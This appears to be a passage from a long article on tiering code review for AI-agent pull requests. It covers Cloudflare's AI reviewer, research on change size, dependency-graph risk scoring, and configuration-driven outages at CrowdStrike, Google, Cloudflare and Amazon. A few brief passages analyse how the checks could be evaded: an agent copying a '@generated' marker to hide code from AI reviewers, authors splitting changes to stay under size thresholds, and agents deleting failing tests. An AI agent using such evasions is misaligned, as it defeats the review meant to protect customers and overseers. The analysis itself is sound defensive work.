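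| Edited, skipped or deleted tests | Every later change to the code they check | One reviewer, who sees which old tests now fail |
| CI workflows | Secrets, publishing rights, other workflows and the checks themselves | Two reviewers, one of whom knows how the project publishes |
| Build and release scripts | Everything that customers install | Two reviewers |
| Lockfiles and versions of borrowed actions | Outside code that runs in CI or in the product | One reviewer |
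| Documentation | Readers who copy its commands, and agents that follow its instructions | Auto-merge for plain text, one reviewer for commands and agent instructions |

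## Cloudflare's code reviewer: tiers set by diff size

Counting changed lines takes no preparation, whereas a path rule needs someone to write and maintain a list of dangerous files. Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, uses both methods but relies mainly on the count. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (April 2026) describes a CI job in which up to seven AI reviewers read each pull request. Each has a speciality, such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate and doubtful findings and posts one comment with a verdict.

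Cloudflare's tiers determine how thoroughly AI reviews a change, but not whether a human must approve it. Cloudflare says the system "isn't a replacement for human code review", at least with today's models. Rating a risky change too low therefore does less harm than at Mirage, where a low tier can mean that nobody reads the change before it merges. The harm is greater if human reviewers skim whatever the AI has already approved.

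### One rule, four diffs

The job adds up the lines that a diff adds and removes, then applies the first of these tests that fits:

1. If the diff touches more than 50 files, or any file whose path suggests security, it gets a full review.
2. If it has at most 10 changed lines in at most 20 files, it gets a trivial review.
3. If it has at most 100 changed lines in at most 20 files, it gets a lite review.
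4. Anything else gets a full review.

A trivial review uses two agents, a general code reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model than usual. A lite review uses four, including specialists in code quality and documentation. Only a full review always includes the security and performance specialists.

| Example diff | Lines counted | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a function to the customer reports page | 100 | Lite |
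| Adds the same function and a blank line | 101 | Full |
| Cuts a timeout in `client.ts` from 30 seconds to 3 | 2 (one removed, one added) | Trivial |
| Corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in `auth/session.ts` | 2 (one removed, one added) | Full |

All the specialists review the version with the blank line. With any threshold, a tiny difference can change the tier, but here that does little harm because both versions get a reasonable review.

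The timeout is more worrying. Suppose `client.ts` asks a bank to charge customers' cards and tries again if no answer arrives in time. The bank usually answers within a second but takes five when busy. With the shorter timeout, the program repeats charges that the bank is still processing and bills customers twice. The diff shows only one number replacing another in an ordinary file, so it gets the lightest review, while the corrected comment, which can't hurt anyone, gets the heaviest.

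The security override depends on file and directory names, which is a common weakness of path rules. In the simplified code that Cloudflare published, it checks only a file's new path. An author who moved a file out of `auth/` and edited a line or two in the same change could therefore get a trivial review, unless the real code also checks the old path.

### What the tiers cost

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 review runs on 48,095 pull requests. Each pull request had 2.7 runs on average because the system reviews it again when the author pushes new commits. Cloudflare's figures by tier cover all but 548 of the runs.

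| Tier | Runs | Share of runs | Average cost | 99% of runs cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | 19% | $0.20 | $0.74 |
| Lite | 27,558 | 21% | $0.67 | $1.95 |
| Full | 78,611 | 60% | $1.68 | $5.05 |

If every run had cost as much as the average full review, the month's bill would have been about $220,000 instead of $155,000. The tiers probably saved less than that difference, because a short diff costs less to review at any depth.

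A full review costs $1.48 more than a trivial one, as much as 53 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If a small change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the specialists would catch another 10% of harmful changes, then by the earlier rule the full review pays whenever the harm would cost more than $14,800. Billing customers twice could easily cost that much. Light machine review makes sense for spelling corrections, but saving $1.48 is a poor reason to use it for every small code change.

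In an emergency, a human reviewer can comment "break glass", and the system approves the change whatever the AI found. Engineers used this override 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests. Cloudflare is proud of this low rate, which suggests that the AI seldom blocks work that people urgently need to ship. The rate is weak evidence that the AI catches faults, because the system is biased towards approval. For example, a pull request with a single warning and no other problems still passes.

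Cloudflare gives no defect rate by tier and no rate of false lows. The security specialist flagged 484 critical problems during the month, but it didn't review trivial diffs, so nobody knows what it would have found in them. Reimann later reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the reviewer has flagged almost 230,000 departures from the company's engineering standards and withheld approval over nearly 16,000 of them, but these figures aren't separated by tier either. Cloudflare could estimate its false lows by giving a random tenth of trivial diffs a full review as well, which would cost about $4,000 a month.

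### Files the AI reviewers never see

Before the agents start, a filter removes files not worth reviewing. It drops lockfiles, third-party code copied into the repository, minified browser code and source maps. It also drops any file with a marker such as `@generated` in its first few lines.

Reviewing generated code is usually a poor use of time. A three-line change to an interface definition can produce 3,000 lines of new client code, and errors in that code usually come from the definition or the generator.

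Database migrations are exempt from the filter. Migration tools often label their files as generated, but a migration changes the structure of the database, and the label doesn't show that anyone intended the change. For example, an engineer might rename a field in the code, and the tool might write a migration that deletes the old column and creates an empty one. Running that migration would destroy the old column's data, and the mistake is visible only in the generated file.

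The filter can hide risky changes from the AI reviewers. A switch to a malicious version of an outside package may appear in a lockfile, sometimes with no other file changed. Because the marker is only text, an agent could also hide its own code from every AI reviewer by copying the top of a generated file into a new one. A team that uses the same filter can catch such files by having CI rerun the generator and compare the output, but it also needs a separate check on dependencies.

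### Where the preference for small changes comes from

Software teams preferred small diffs long before they had coding agents. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line as changes grew, and SmartBear advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The measure is flawed because a large change full of routine code may have fewer defects per line to find. Some later articles give precise figures without a source. For example, the engineering website knaisoma reports that reviewers catch defects in 87% of changes under 100 lines and in 28% of those above 1,000.

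In its public guide for engineers, Google calls 100 lines a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 usually too large, and it lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that the median change at Google was 24 lines. But Google kept changes small so that people could review them well, and it still required review for small ones, whereas a tier that gives small diffs less scrutiny treats small size as a reason to review less.

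Kamei and colleagues (2013) also tried to predict which commits would cause defects, using 14 measures, including lines added, files touched and the author's experience, on 11 projects. Their models identified 64% of the commits that later caused defects. Size helps predict defects because every extra line is another chance to make a mistake. But *Code Churn* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that when a reader has time for only a fixed number of lines, starting with the smallest changes generally uncovers more faulty ones than using trained models does. Small changes are less likely to be faulty, but they are so quick to read that checking them can still be worthwhile.

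Purushothaman and Perry (2005) estimated that a one-line change to the telephone-switching software they studied had just under a 4% chance of introducing a fault.

### Size and review of agents' pull requests

Agents' pull requests are not reliably larger than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people and found medians of 90 and 88 changed lines. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found no significant difference in changed lines. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same dataset reach opposite conclusions depending on which agents and repositories they include.

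A 100-line threshold is awkward for agents' pull requests because their median size is 90 lines. Roughly half would fall below it and get a lighter review, unless the rule's other tests catch them.

Large pull requests get worse reviews. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 merged multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each extra file lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files lower them by about 60%. They also cite an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than the same kind of bug in the last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it.

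Large changes by agents are also harder to merge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent examined. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger changes conflict with other people's edits more often. Neither result measures defects. Maintainers may reject a large change only because they have no time to read it.

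The evidence on bugs is less clear. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, hidden bugs were in over 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than 20. The measure is broad, the link with size is weak, and small pull requests may often be fixes to files that already had problems. The result doesn't support a policy that assumes small pull requests are safe, though it doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

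Size can also stay the same while quality changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports on Chen and Stratton's Harvard study of 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, while the size of pull requests stayed flat. Stricter approval rules after outages may explain part of the rise, but a tier set by line count would have treated pull requests the same before and after adoption.

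AI review alone doesn't seem to relieve the people who face these queues. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. They may have turned to it because they were already behind, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless.

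### Large diffs are worse, but small ones aren't safe

The evidence mostly supports the claim that large diffs contain more defects and get worse reviews, but it doesn't follow that small diffs are safe.

In the rule p × d × L > c, the size of a change helps estimate p, the chance that the change is harmful, and d, the chance that a reviewer notices, but it is almost no help in estimating L, the loss. Suppose a 1,000-line feature for an internal newsletter has a 20% chance of a fault that would cost $1,000, while the two-line timeout change has a 1% chance of a fault that would cost $200,000. The feature is 20 times as likely to have a fault, but its expected loss is $200, compared with $2,000 for the timeout change. A reviewer is also more likely to spot a fault in two lines than in a thousand, so reviewing the timeout change is an even better use of the reviewer's time.

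Several companies have reached the same view from experience. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, notes that one line of billing code can carry more risk than a much larger documentation update. North calls size-based review "wrong in both directions", because it also has people spend hours reviewing thousands of lines of regenerated client code. Cloudflare's own outages have shown that a small configuration change can do a lot of damage.

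A diff's line count may understate how much code changes. At Rewind, when an internal library gets a new version, dozens of services adopt it through one-line pull requests. North is comfortable with AI approving these because people have already reviewed the library's code. That reason doesn't apply to libraries from outside the company.

A large diff is still a good reason to raise a tier. Rewind's AI reviewer refuses diffs above about 10,000 lines, on the grounds that no reviewer, human or machine, can keep that much in mind. Cloudflare's 50-file limit also leads to closer review of large changes. But it is a mistake to let a low line or file count lower the tier of code that nobody has otherwise rated.

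### How splitting a change defeats a threshold

A size threshold applies to each pull request separately, so an author can stay under it by splitting up a change. At Cloudflare, a 150-line change would get a full review. If the author split it into fifteen ten-line pull requests, each would get a trivial review unless a file path triggered the override. At average prices, the fifteen reviews would cost $3.00 in total, compared with $1.68 for one full review, and the security specialist would review none of the code.

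The pieces of a split change can also look safer than the whole, because no single diff contains the entire fault. An agent could split the faulty report download from the Mirage example into two pull requests. The first adds the function, which is harmless while nothing calls it. The second adds a web address that calls it, in a diff that looks like the diff for any other new page.

Authors can split large changes into smaller ones without bad intentions. *The software industry* (apenwarr, 2026) describes teams that limit pull requests to about 500 lines, so a 6,000-line feature becomes twelve pull requests. An agent instructed to keep its pull requests under 100 lines will routinely put its work in the lower tiers.

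Splitting can also make honest review harder. Rootly, which makes incident-management software, dropped its limit of a couple of hundred lines after two years, as it explains in *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule*. When its agents divided features into a series of pull requests, reviewers had to understand the whole feature to judge any part. Comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions in the fourth. An engineer at Google Cloud had similar trouble with an enormous agent-written feature, as reviewers approved the simple pieces while related ones waited.

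Rootly now labels pull requests by risk. A 3,000-line feature can count as low-risk if it changes no data structures or shared interfaces and a setting called a feature flag keeps it switched off when it is merged. Staff turn it on for themselves first and then for a few customers. This is a sensible use of staged rollout, but it works only if the flag keeps the new code from running, so the line that checks the flag deserves a careful reading even if it is short.

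Path rules work much better than size rules for changes split across pull requests, because a listed file stays in the high tier whichever pull request it is in. Under a size rule, each piece gets a lighter review than the whole change would have. A team that wants to keep a size limit can add up the lines from all pull requests for the same task and apply the tier for the total to each one.

### Measuring reach through the dependency graph

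A better automatic measure would be how much other code relies on the code that changed. Much of this information is in import statements, which name the other files that a file uses. A tool can use these statements to build a dependency graph, a map of which parts of a program use which others.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a free tool that works this way. It treats each folder as a module and gives every module a risk score between 0 and 1:

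**risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, fan-in ÷ 10)**

Fan-in is the number of other modules that import the module. The first half of the formula represents instability, and the second represents the harm a mistake would cause. Each half has a cap, so 200 importing modules count the same as ten.

Their example is FastAPI, a popular framework for building web services in Python. Its tests module had 18 commits in 90 days and a fan-in of 41:

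risk = ½ × (18 ÷ 20) + ½ × 1 = 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95

The tool also works out a change's blast radius, which consists of the changed modules and every module that depends on them, directly or through others. From the size of the blast radius and the highest risk score inside it, the tool sets one of four levels:

- **Level 0:** the tests of the changed modules must pass.
- **Level 1:** the tests of every module in the blast radius must pass.
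- **Level 2:** the change also needs a style check, a scan for exposed passwords and a review that looks hard for faults.
- **Level 3:** a human must approve it as well.

An edit to FastAPI's core package reaches 177 of the project's 195 modules (91%) and gets level 3. The level is the same whether the edit is two lines or 2,000, and even if the author splits it into ten pull requests. Edits to 149 of the modules get level 0, and edits to only eight get level 3.

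The method can also wrongly rate many changes as high-risk. In Gin, a web framework with only seven modules, it assigns level 3 to edits in four of them because the folders are large and closely connected.

False lows are a bigger problem. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that import statements miss some connections, for instance when a program chooses which code to load while running. Two services that share a database may have no import in common. If the timeout from the earlier example is in a settings file that the program reads at startup, the graph may show nothing that depends on it.

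Fan-in also measures a module's reach within the code rather than among users. Every customer may pass through a login module that only the program's start-up file imports. With two commits in 90 days and a fan-in of one, that module would score ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.10, far below FastAPI's tests. The formula doesn't account for how badly a failure would hurt people, and Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether high-scoring modules cause more incidents. They did test the tool's merge gate, which blocked all nine cheating methods they scripted, including deleting a failing test.

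A team could use the graph to raise the tier of a short diff when much of the codebase depends on the code it changes, and set a minimum tier by hand for login and payment code.

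## CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare: outages from configuration and data

A program's behaviour depends on the settings and data it reads while it runs, as well as on the code it imports. Companies often handle settings and data less strictly than code, releasing a new version of a program in stages but sending new settings for it to every machine within seconds. Between July 2024 and December 2025, this practice led to four large outages at CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare.

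None of the companies attributed the fault to an AI agent in its incident report. The outages are still relevant to review tiers for agents' changes, because agents also edit configuration, and a policy such as Camunda's can let a configuration change merge without human review.

### CrowdStrike: the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. On Windows, part of the sensor is a kernel driver, which runs inside the core of the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer.

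CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensor. New code went through automated and manual tests before going to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released new patterns for detecting attacks, known as Rapid Response Content, without a staged rollout or a choice of version. It classed them as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", and wanted them to reach customers as fast as attackers changed their methods.

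CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how one of these patterns crashed Windows:

1. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for these patterns, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never needed to look at the missing value.
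3. CrowdStrike released four patterns in March and April. They had wildcards in the same place and worked as expected.
4. On 19 July it released two more, one of which looked for specific text in the 21st field. An automated validator passed it, because the validator also expected 21 inputs.
5. Sensors tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached invalid memory and crashed the computer.

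CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The crash affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

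CrowdStrike says it released the July patterns because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier patterns. That success was weak evidence because none of the earlier patterns had used the broken part of the sensor. The long clean record of a pre-approved IT change is equally weak evidence once the change's environment is different.

### Google Cloud: blank fields in a policy

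Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to Google's APIs is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Each region has its own copy. Each copy reads its policies from a database that replicates new entries around the world almost at once, because a customer's quota applies everywhere.

On 29 May 2025 Google added code for a new kind of quota check, according to its incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Google released the code region by region, but the new code never ran during the rollout because no policy yet triggered it. The code couldn't handle missing values, and it had no feature flag to switch it on gradually. Google says it would have caught the fault in staging, its test environment, if the code had had a flag.

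At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. In an initial analysis posted after service had recovered, Google attributed the outage to an "invalid automated quota update". This suggests that a program wrote the policy, though such automation need not involve AI.

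Requests failed across more than 70 Google Cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Docs and Google Meet. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They were ready to deploy the new code's off switch after about 25 minutes and had deployed it everywhere within 40. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in the Iowa region, where the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the database at once and overloaded it. Google did not post its first public report until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status service.

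### Cloudflare, 18 November: a file that nobody edited

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a customer's website is a person or a program. The model reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

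*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains how a security improvement led to duplicate entries in the file. Engineers were changing the database's permissions to control access more precisely. At 11:05 UTC they let users see some underlying tables that had been hidden from the query. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now found the columns in two places and listed many features more than once.

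Bot Management normally used about 60 features. The software that carries customers' traffic had set aside memory for 200, and the duplicates took the file past that limit. The newer version of the software stopped with an error, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked people.

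Cloudflare rolled out the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The file was regenerated every five minutes, but it was bad only when the run used an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too.

Prince calls it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, with most of its core traffic interrupted. Errors began at 11:20 or 11:28 (Prince gives both times), traffic was largely back by 14:30, and everything worked again by 17:06. Cloudflare's later *Code Orange* (2025) reports about two hours and ten minutes of significant failure.

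### Cloudflare, 5 December: switching off a test tool

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each web request in memory to inspect it, and engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the maximum from 128 KB to 1 MB.

During the rollout, Cloudflare noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool wasn't needed at the time and had no effect on customers' traffic, so Cloudflare switched it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

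The engineers followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule. It had worked several times before, but they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. Cloudflare's older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for many years.

Customers who used both the older software and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules served error pages from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. After the November outage, Cloudflare had begun work on releasing configuration in stages but hadn't finished it.

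### The delivery route set the blast radius

In all four cases, a small, routine change gave existing code an input it had never handled. That input then reached machines around the world before anyone could see its effects.

The December outage allows a nearly controlled comparison of two changes. The first altered how the firewall handled customers' requests, and most engineers would have reviewed it more closely than the second, which turned off an internal tool. The first change went out gradually and exposed a compatibility problem before it hurt anyone. The second went out everywhere at once and broke more than a quarter of the traffic.

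The size of the diff would not have shown the risk either. At CrowdStrike, one field in one pattern crashed 8.5 million computers. The file that caused Cloudflare's November outage had no diff, because a program generated a new version every five minutes. Path rules can't send such a file to a reviewer, because it never appears in a pull request.

Testing and staging the code that reads the data would not have been enough. Google released its new quota check region by region, and CrowdStrike put sensor 7.11 through its usual staged process. Both rollouts went smoothly because the data that would trigger the faults didn't exist yet. A staged rollout tests only the code that runs during it, so new data needs a staged rollout of its own.

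Many engineers recommend treating configuration as code, which often means keeping settings in a repository where changes go through pull requests, CI and review. Those steps are useful, but a setting can pass all of them and still reach every server ten seconds after the merge. The three companies released code gradually and monitored it for problems, but their procedures for configuration and data lacked this step.

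### Whether a reviewer would have caught the faults

A higher review tier would have required a person, or a second person, to review each change that triggered an outage. The table shows what that reviewer would have seen.

| Outage | What the reviewer would have seen | What they would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A pattern with 21 fields, as the definitions file required | The sensor's code supplied only 20 |
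| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A quota policy with some blank fields | The new code crashed on blanks |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | More precise database permissions | A query that built a file for the whole network didn't say which database it meant |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | The standard procedure for disabling a rule, applied to an unused tool | Nobody had disabled that type of rule before, and the old code couldn't handle it |

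Google's outage is the strongest case for human review, because the blank fields were visible. A careful reviewer might have asked whether they were intentional, but might just as easily have assumed they were optional. A program that rejects blank fields would catch them more reliably, with almost no effort.

For the other three, the reviewer's chance of catching the harm (d in the earlier formula) was probably close to zero. The CrowdStrike pattern matched its specification. A Cloudflare reviewer could have searched for every query the new permissions affected, but that is a lot to expect from someone approving a security improvement. In December, the engineers were responding to a vulnerability and had a written procedure, so an extra approver would most likely have confirmed that they were following it.

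Reviewers of the older code had a better chance of catching the faults. They could have found CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 and 20 in February 2024, and the missing check in Google's new code in May 2025. In Cloudflare's newer software, the line that failed called `.unwrap()`, which stops a Rust program if an operation has returned an error. An experienced Rust programmer would recognise the risk, but might have accepted it for a file with 60 features and room for 200.

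This suggests using the high tier's two reviewers for any code that reads data the company distributes everywhere, rather than for every small configuration change. The reviewers would mainly check what the program does when that data is missing, malformed or too long.

On 20 February 2026 Cloudflare had another outage, caused by new code that had passed review and testing. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task requested blocks marked `pending_delete` from another program but left the value after that label empty. The other program ignored the empty label and returned every block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the task began deleting them all.

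A reviewer could have found this fault by reading the request alongside the code that handled it. But the review and tests focused on the steps a customer would follow, and didn't cover the task running by itself. Nobody noticed the fault during the 15 days the code sat in the main branch before Cloudflare released it.

### When a staged rollout can replace a review

The earlier formula puts the value of a review at p × d × L, the chance of harm times the chance that the reviewer catches it times the loss. A staged rollout can go into the same terms. Let v be the chance that a fault shows itself in the first stage, and f the share of the full loss that occurs before the rollout stops. The rollout is then worth

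**p × v × (1 − f) × L.**

Since p and L appear in both, the staged rollout prevents more harm than the review whenever v × (1 − f) is greater than d. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting a fault in a configuration change, the review prevents 5% of the expected loss. A staged rollout prevents about 94% (0.95 × 0.99) if its first stage covers 1% of machines and 95% of faults show up there. If CrowdStrike had first sent its pattern to 1% of the computers that later crashed, and stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed. If it had started with its own staff, as it did for code, customers' computers might not have crashed at all.

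The first stage could have been short. In December, Cloudflare's automatic alarms went off three minutes after the change. In November, an automated test detected Cloudflare's problem at 11:31, three minutes after the later of Prince's two start times. Google's engineers were working on their outage within two minutes. A ten-minute pause after the first 1% of machines might have been enough in each case, although a failure on 1% of machines is harder to notice than one on all of them.

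All four faults caused crashes or error pages, so v was high. Many other faults cause neither. If a configuration change accidentally lets customers see one another's files, pages still load normally and the error rate stays flat. The faulty report download in the Mirage example would have passed through every stage because customers' own downloads worked. For faults like these, v is close to zero, and a slower release only delays full exposure. To catch them, a team needs a reviewer who understands the permissions or, better still, a test that logs in as one customer and tries to read another's data.

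A staged rollout is also less effective when the harm is hard to undo. Cloudflare applied the February 2026 deletions gradually, and an engineer stopped them after about 1,100 of 4,306 customer-owned address blocks. Some customers could restore their service from a dashboard. For about 300 blocks, the task had also removed the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to rebuild those settings. The deletions lasted 50 minutes, but the incident lasted more than six hours.

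But a detection pattern that takes a day to reach every customer leaves most of them exposed to a new attack for part of that day, which is why CrowdStrike and Cloudflare built ways to deploy quickly. Cloudflare later concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". The December change, for example, did not need it, because leaving an unused tool switched on for another ten minutes would have done no harm.

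Off switches are the hardest case because releasing one quickly may be necessary to end an outage, as it was at Google, but can also cause one, as it did at Cloudflare. A reasonable policy is to allow instant release only when customers are already affected, and to test each type of switch on a few machines beforehand.

### What the companies changed

After their outages, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare mostly chose to deliver changes in stages and write code that tolerates bad data. None of them announced that a human would have to approve every configuration change.

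On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the number of inputs in the definitions with the number the sensor supplies, and put it into production eight days later. The sensor also no longer reads past the end of the list. Automated tests use a specific value in every field instead of relying on wildcards. CrowdStrike tests each new pattern individually, then releases it to a small group of machines, and then to larger groups with a wait between them. Customers can choose when and where to receive the updates. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, which fits the view that human attention was more useful there than on each new pattern.

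Google promised to roll out globally replicated data in increments, even where there are business reasons to update it everywhere at once, and to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. It also planned to make Service Control "fail open", so that if a check breaks, the program lets requests through. This is reasonable for a quota check, since the harm is that a few customers may briefly exceed their limits. It would be dangerous for a login check, because people could get in without being authenticated, so someone has to decide separately for each system.

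On 27 February 2026, another configuration change at Google disrupted the Gemini API for one hour and 58 minutes. The change, made to the safety filter that serves all Gemini models, activated a faulty code path. In response, Google Cloud (2026) promised mandatory validation checkpoints in its rollouts.

### Code Orange in 2026

Cloudflare's response was the most extensive. On 19 December 2025 it announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme that took priority over all other work. The company already released software first to its own employees, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If something went wrong, it reversed the release automatically. Cloudflare said it had not applied this method to configuration, and planned to do so by the end of March 2026. The programme also covered how systems handle bad data and how engineers access their own tools during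 an outage.

Cloudflare had more incidents before it finished Code Orange. On 22 January, according to Cloudflare, an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to announce network routes that it shouldn't have. The deletion task that caused the February outage was part of Code Orange, and was meant to replace a risky manual procedure with a safer automated one. At the time, Cloudflare was still building the improved system for staging changes to customers' addresses.

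On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. The programme's main product is Snapstone, an internal tool that bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if necessary. It handles both data files like the one behind November's outage and switches like the one behind December's. Cloudflare says internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly, so some evidently still do.

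Cloudflare's servers now keep using the last good configuration when they can't read a new one, which the company calls failing stale. If they had done this in November, Bot Management would have used a slightly old list of features, and customers would probably have noticed nothing. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some systems for different groups of customers. Each update to Workers, which runs customers' own programs, goes to the free plan's copy first. Cloudflare released more than 50 Workers updates this way in one week, so staging doesn't have to make releases less frequent.

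The company also wrote down its engineering standards in a set of rules, the Codex, which its AI code reviewer enforces. One rule bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build files. Cloudflare says that if such rules had been in force earlier, both outages "would have been rejected merge requests". That is believable for the Rust code behind the November outage. The claim is weaker for December, because the faulty code was many years old and a reviewer that reads new changes would have had no reason to look at it. Cloudflare also wrote the rules knowing what had gone wrong. The next fault may be of a different kind, as it was in February, when one program sent an empty value and another misread it.

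The announcement does not give the number of configuration incidents before and after the programme, so the strongest evidence for it is the reasoning behind it. That reasoning is good, at least for faults that show up quickly and a team can reverse.

A tier policy can record how each type of configuration reaches production. A setting that goes out in stages, with automatic reversal, can go in a low tier if its likely failures are visible and reversible. If a setting reaches every machine at once, the team should first try to release it in stages instead, and require a knowledgeable reviewer until it does. The rollout tool's code and settings, including the thresholds at which it stops a release, belong in the highest tier, because a fault there could remove the protection from every change that depends on the tool.

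## Amazon's retail outages: tiers set by system

In March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping website and app, Amazon's retail business set review tiers by service. A service is a program that runs separately and does one job, such as taking payments or working out delivery dates. For 90 days, any change to one of about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers, whether it was a large feature or one line of configuration.

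Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages. The answer affects whether extra review should go to changes made with AI or to changes that could do the most damage.

### What happened, and who says so

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. Business Insider described two of them from internal documents. An incident on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and according to the documents, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, contributed to it. An outage on 5 March led to the loss of 6.3 million orders after someone changed a production system outside the formal approval process.

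The 5 March outage lasted six hours. Shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, then asked engineers to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes the Financial Times on the briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents with a high blast radius. The newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one left out the reference to AI. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the meeting.

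| Question | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | Financial Times: AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern since the third quarter | One of the recent incidents |
| What did the AI do? | Business Insider: Q contributed to the 2 March incident | It gave an engineer wrong advice, based on an outdated internal wiki |
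| Did AI write faulty code? | Early Financial Times coverage suggested so, according to Amazon | No |
| Is there a new approval rule for AI users? | Financial Times: senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | No |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice but makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The internal document also covered several months, while Amazon was describing one week. The deleted line is weak evidence either way, because a manager might remove a claim for being wrong or for being embarrassing.

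The conflict over senior sign-off is harder to resolve. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. This is consistent with Business Insider's report that changes to critical systems need two reviewers, because that rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the change. But the denial contradicts the Financial Times report, unless the briefing note described a plan that Amazon later dropped.

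### The 90-day reset

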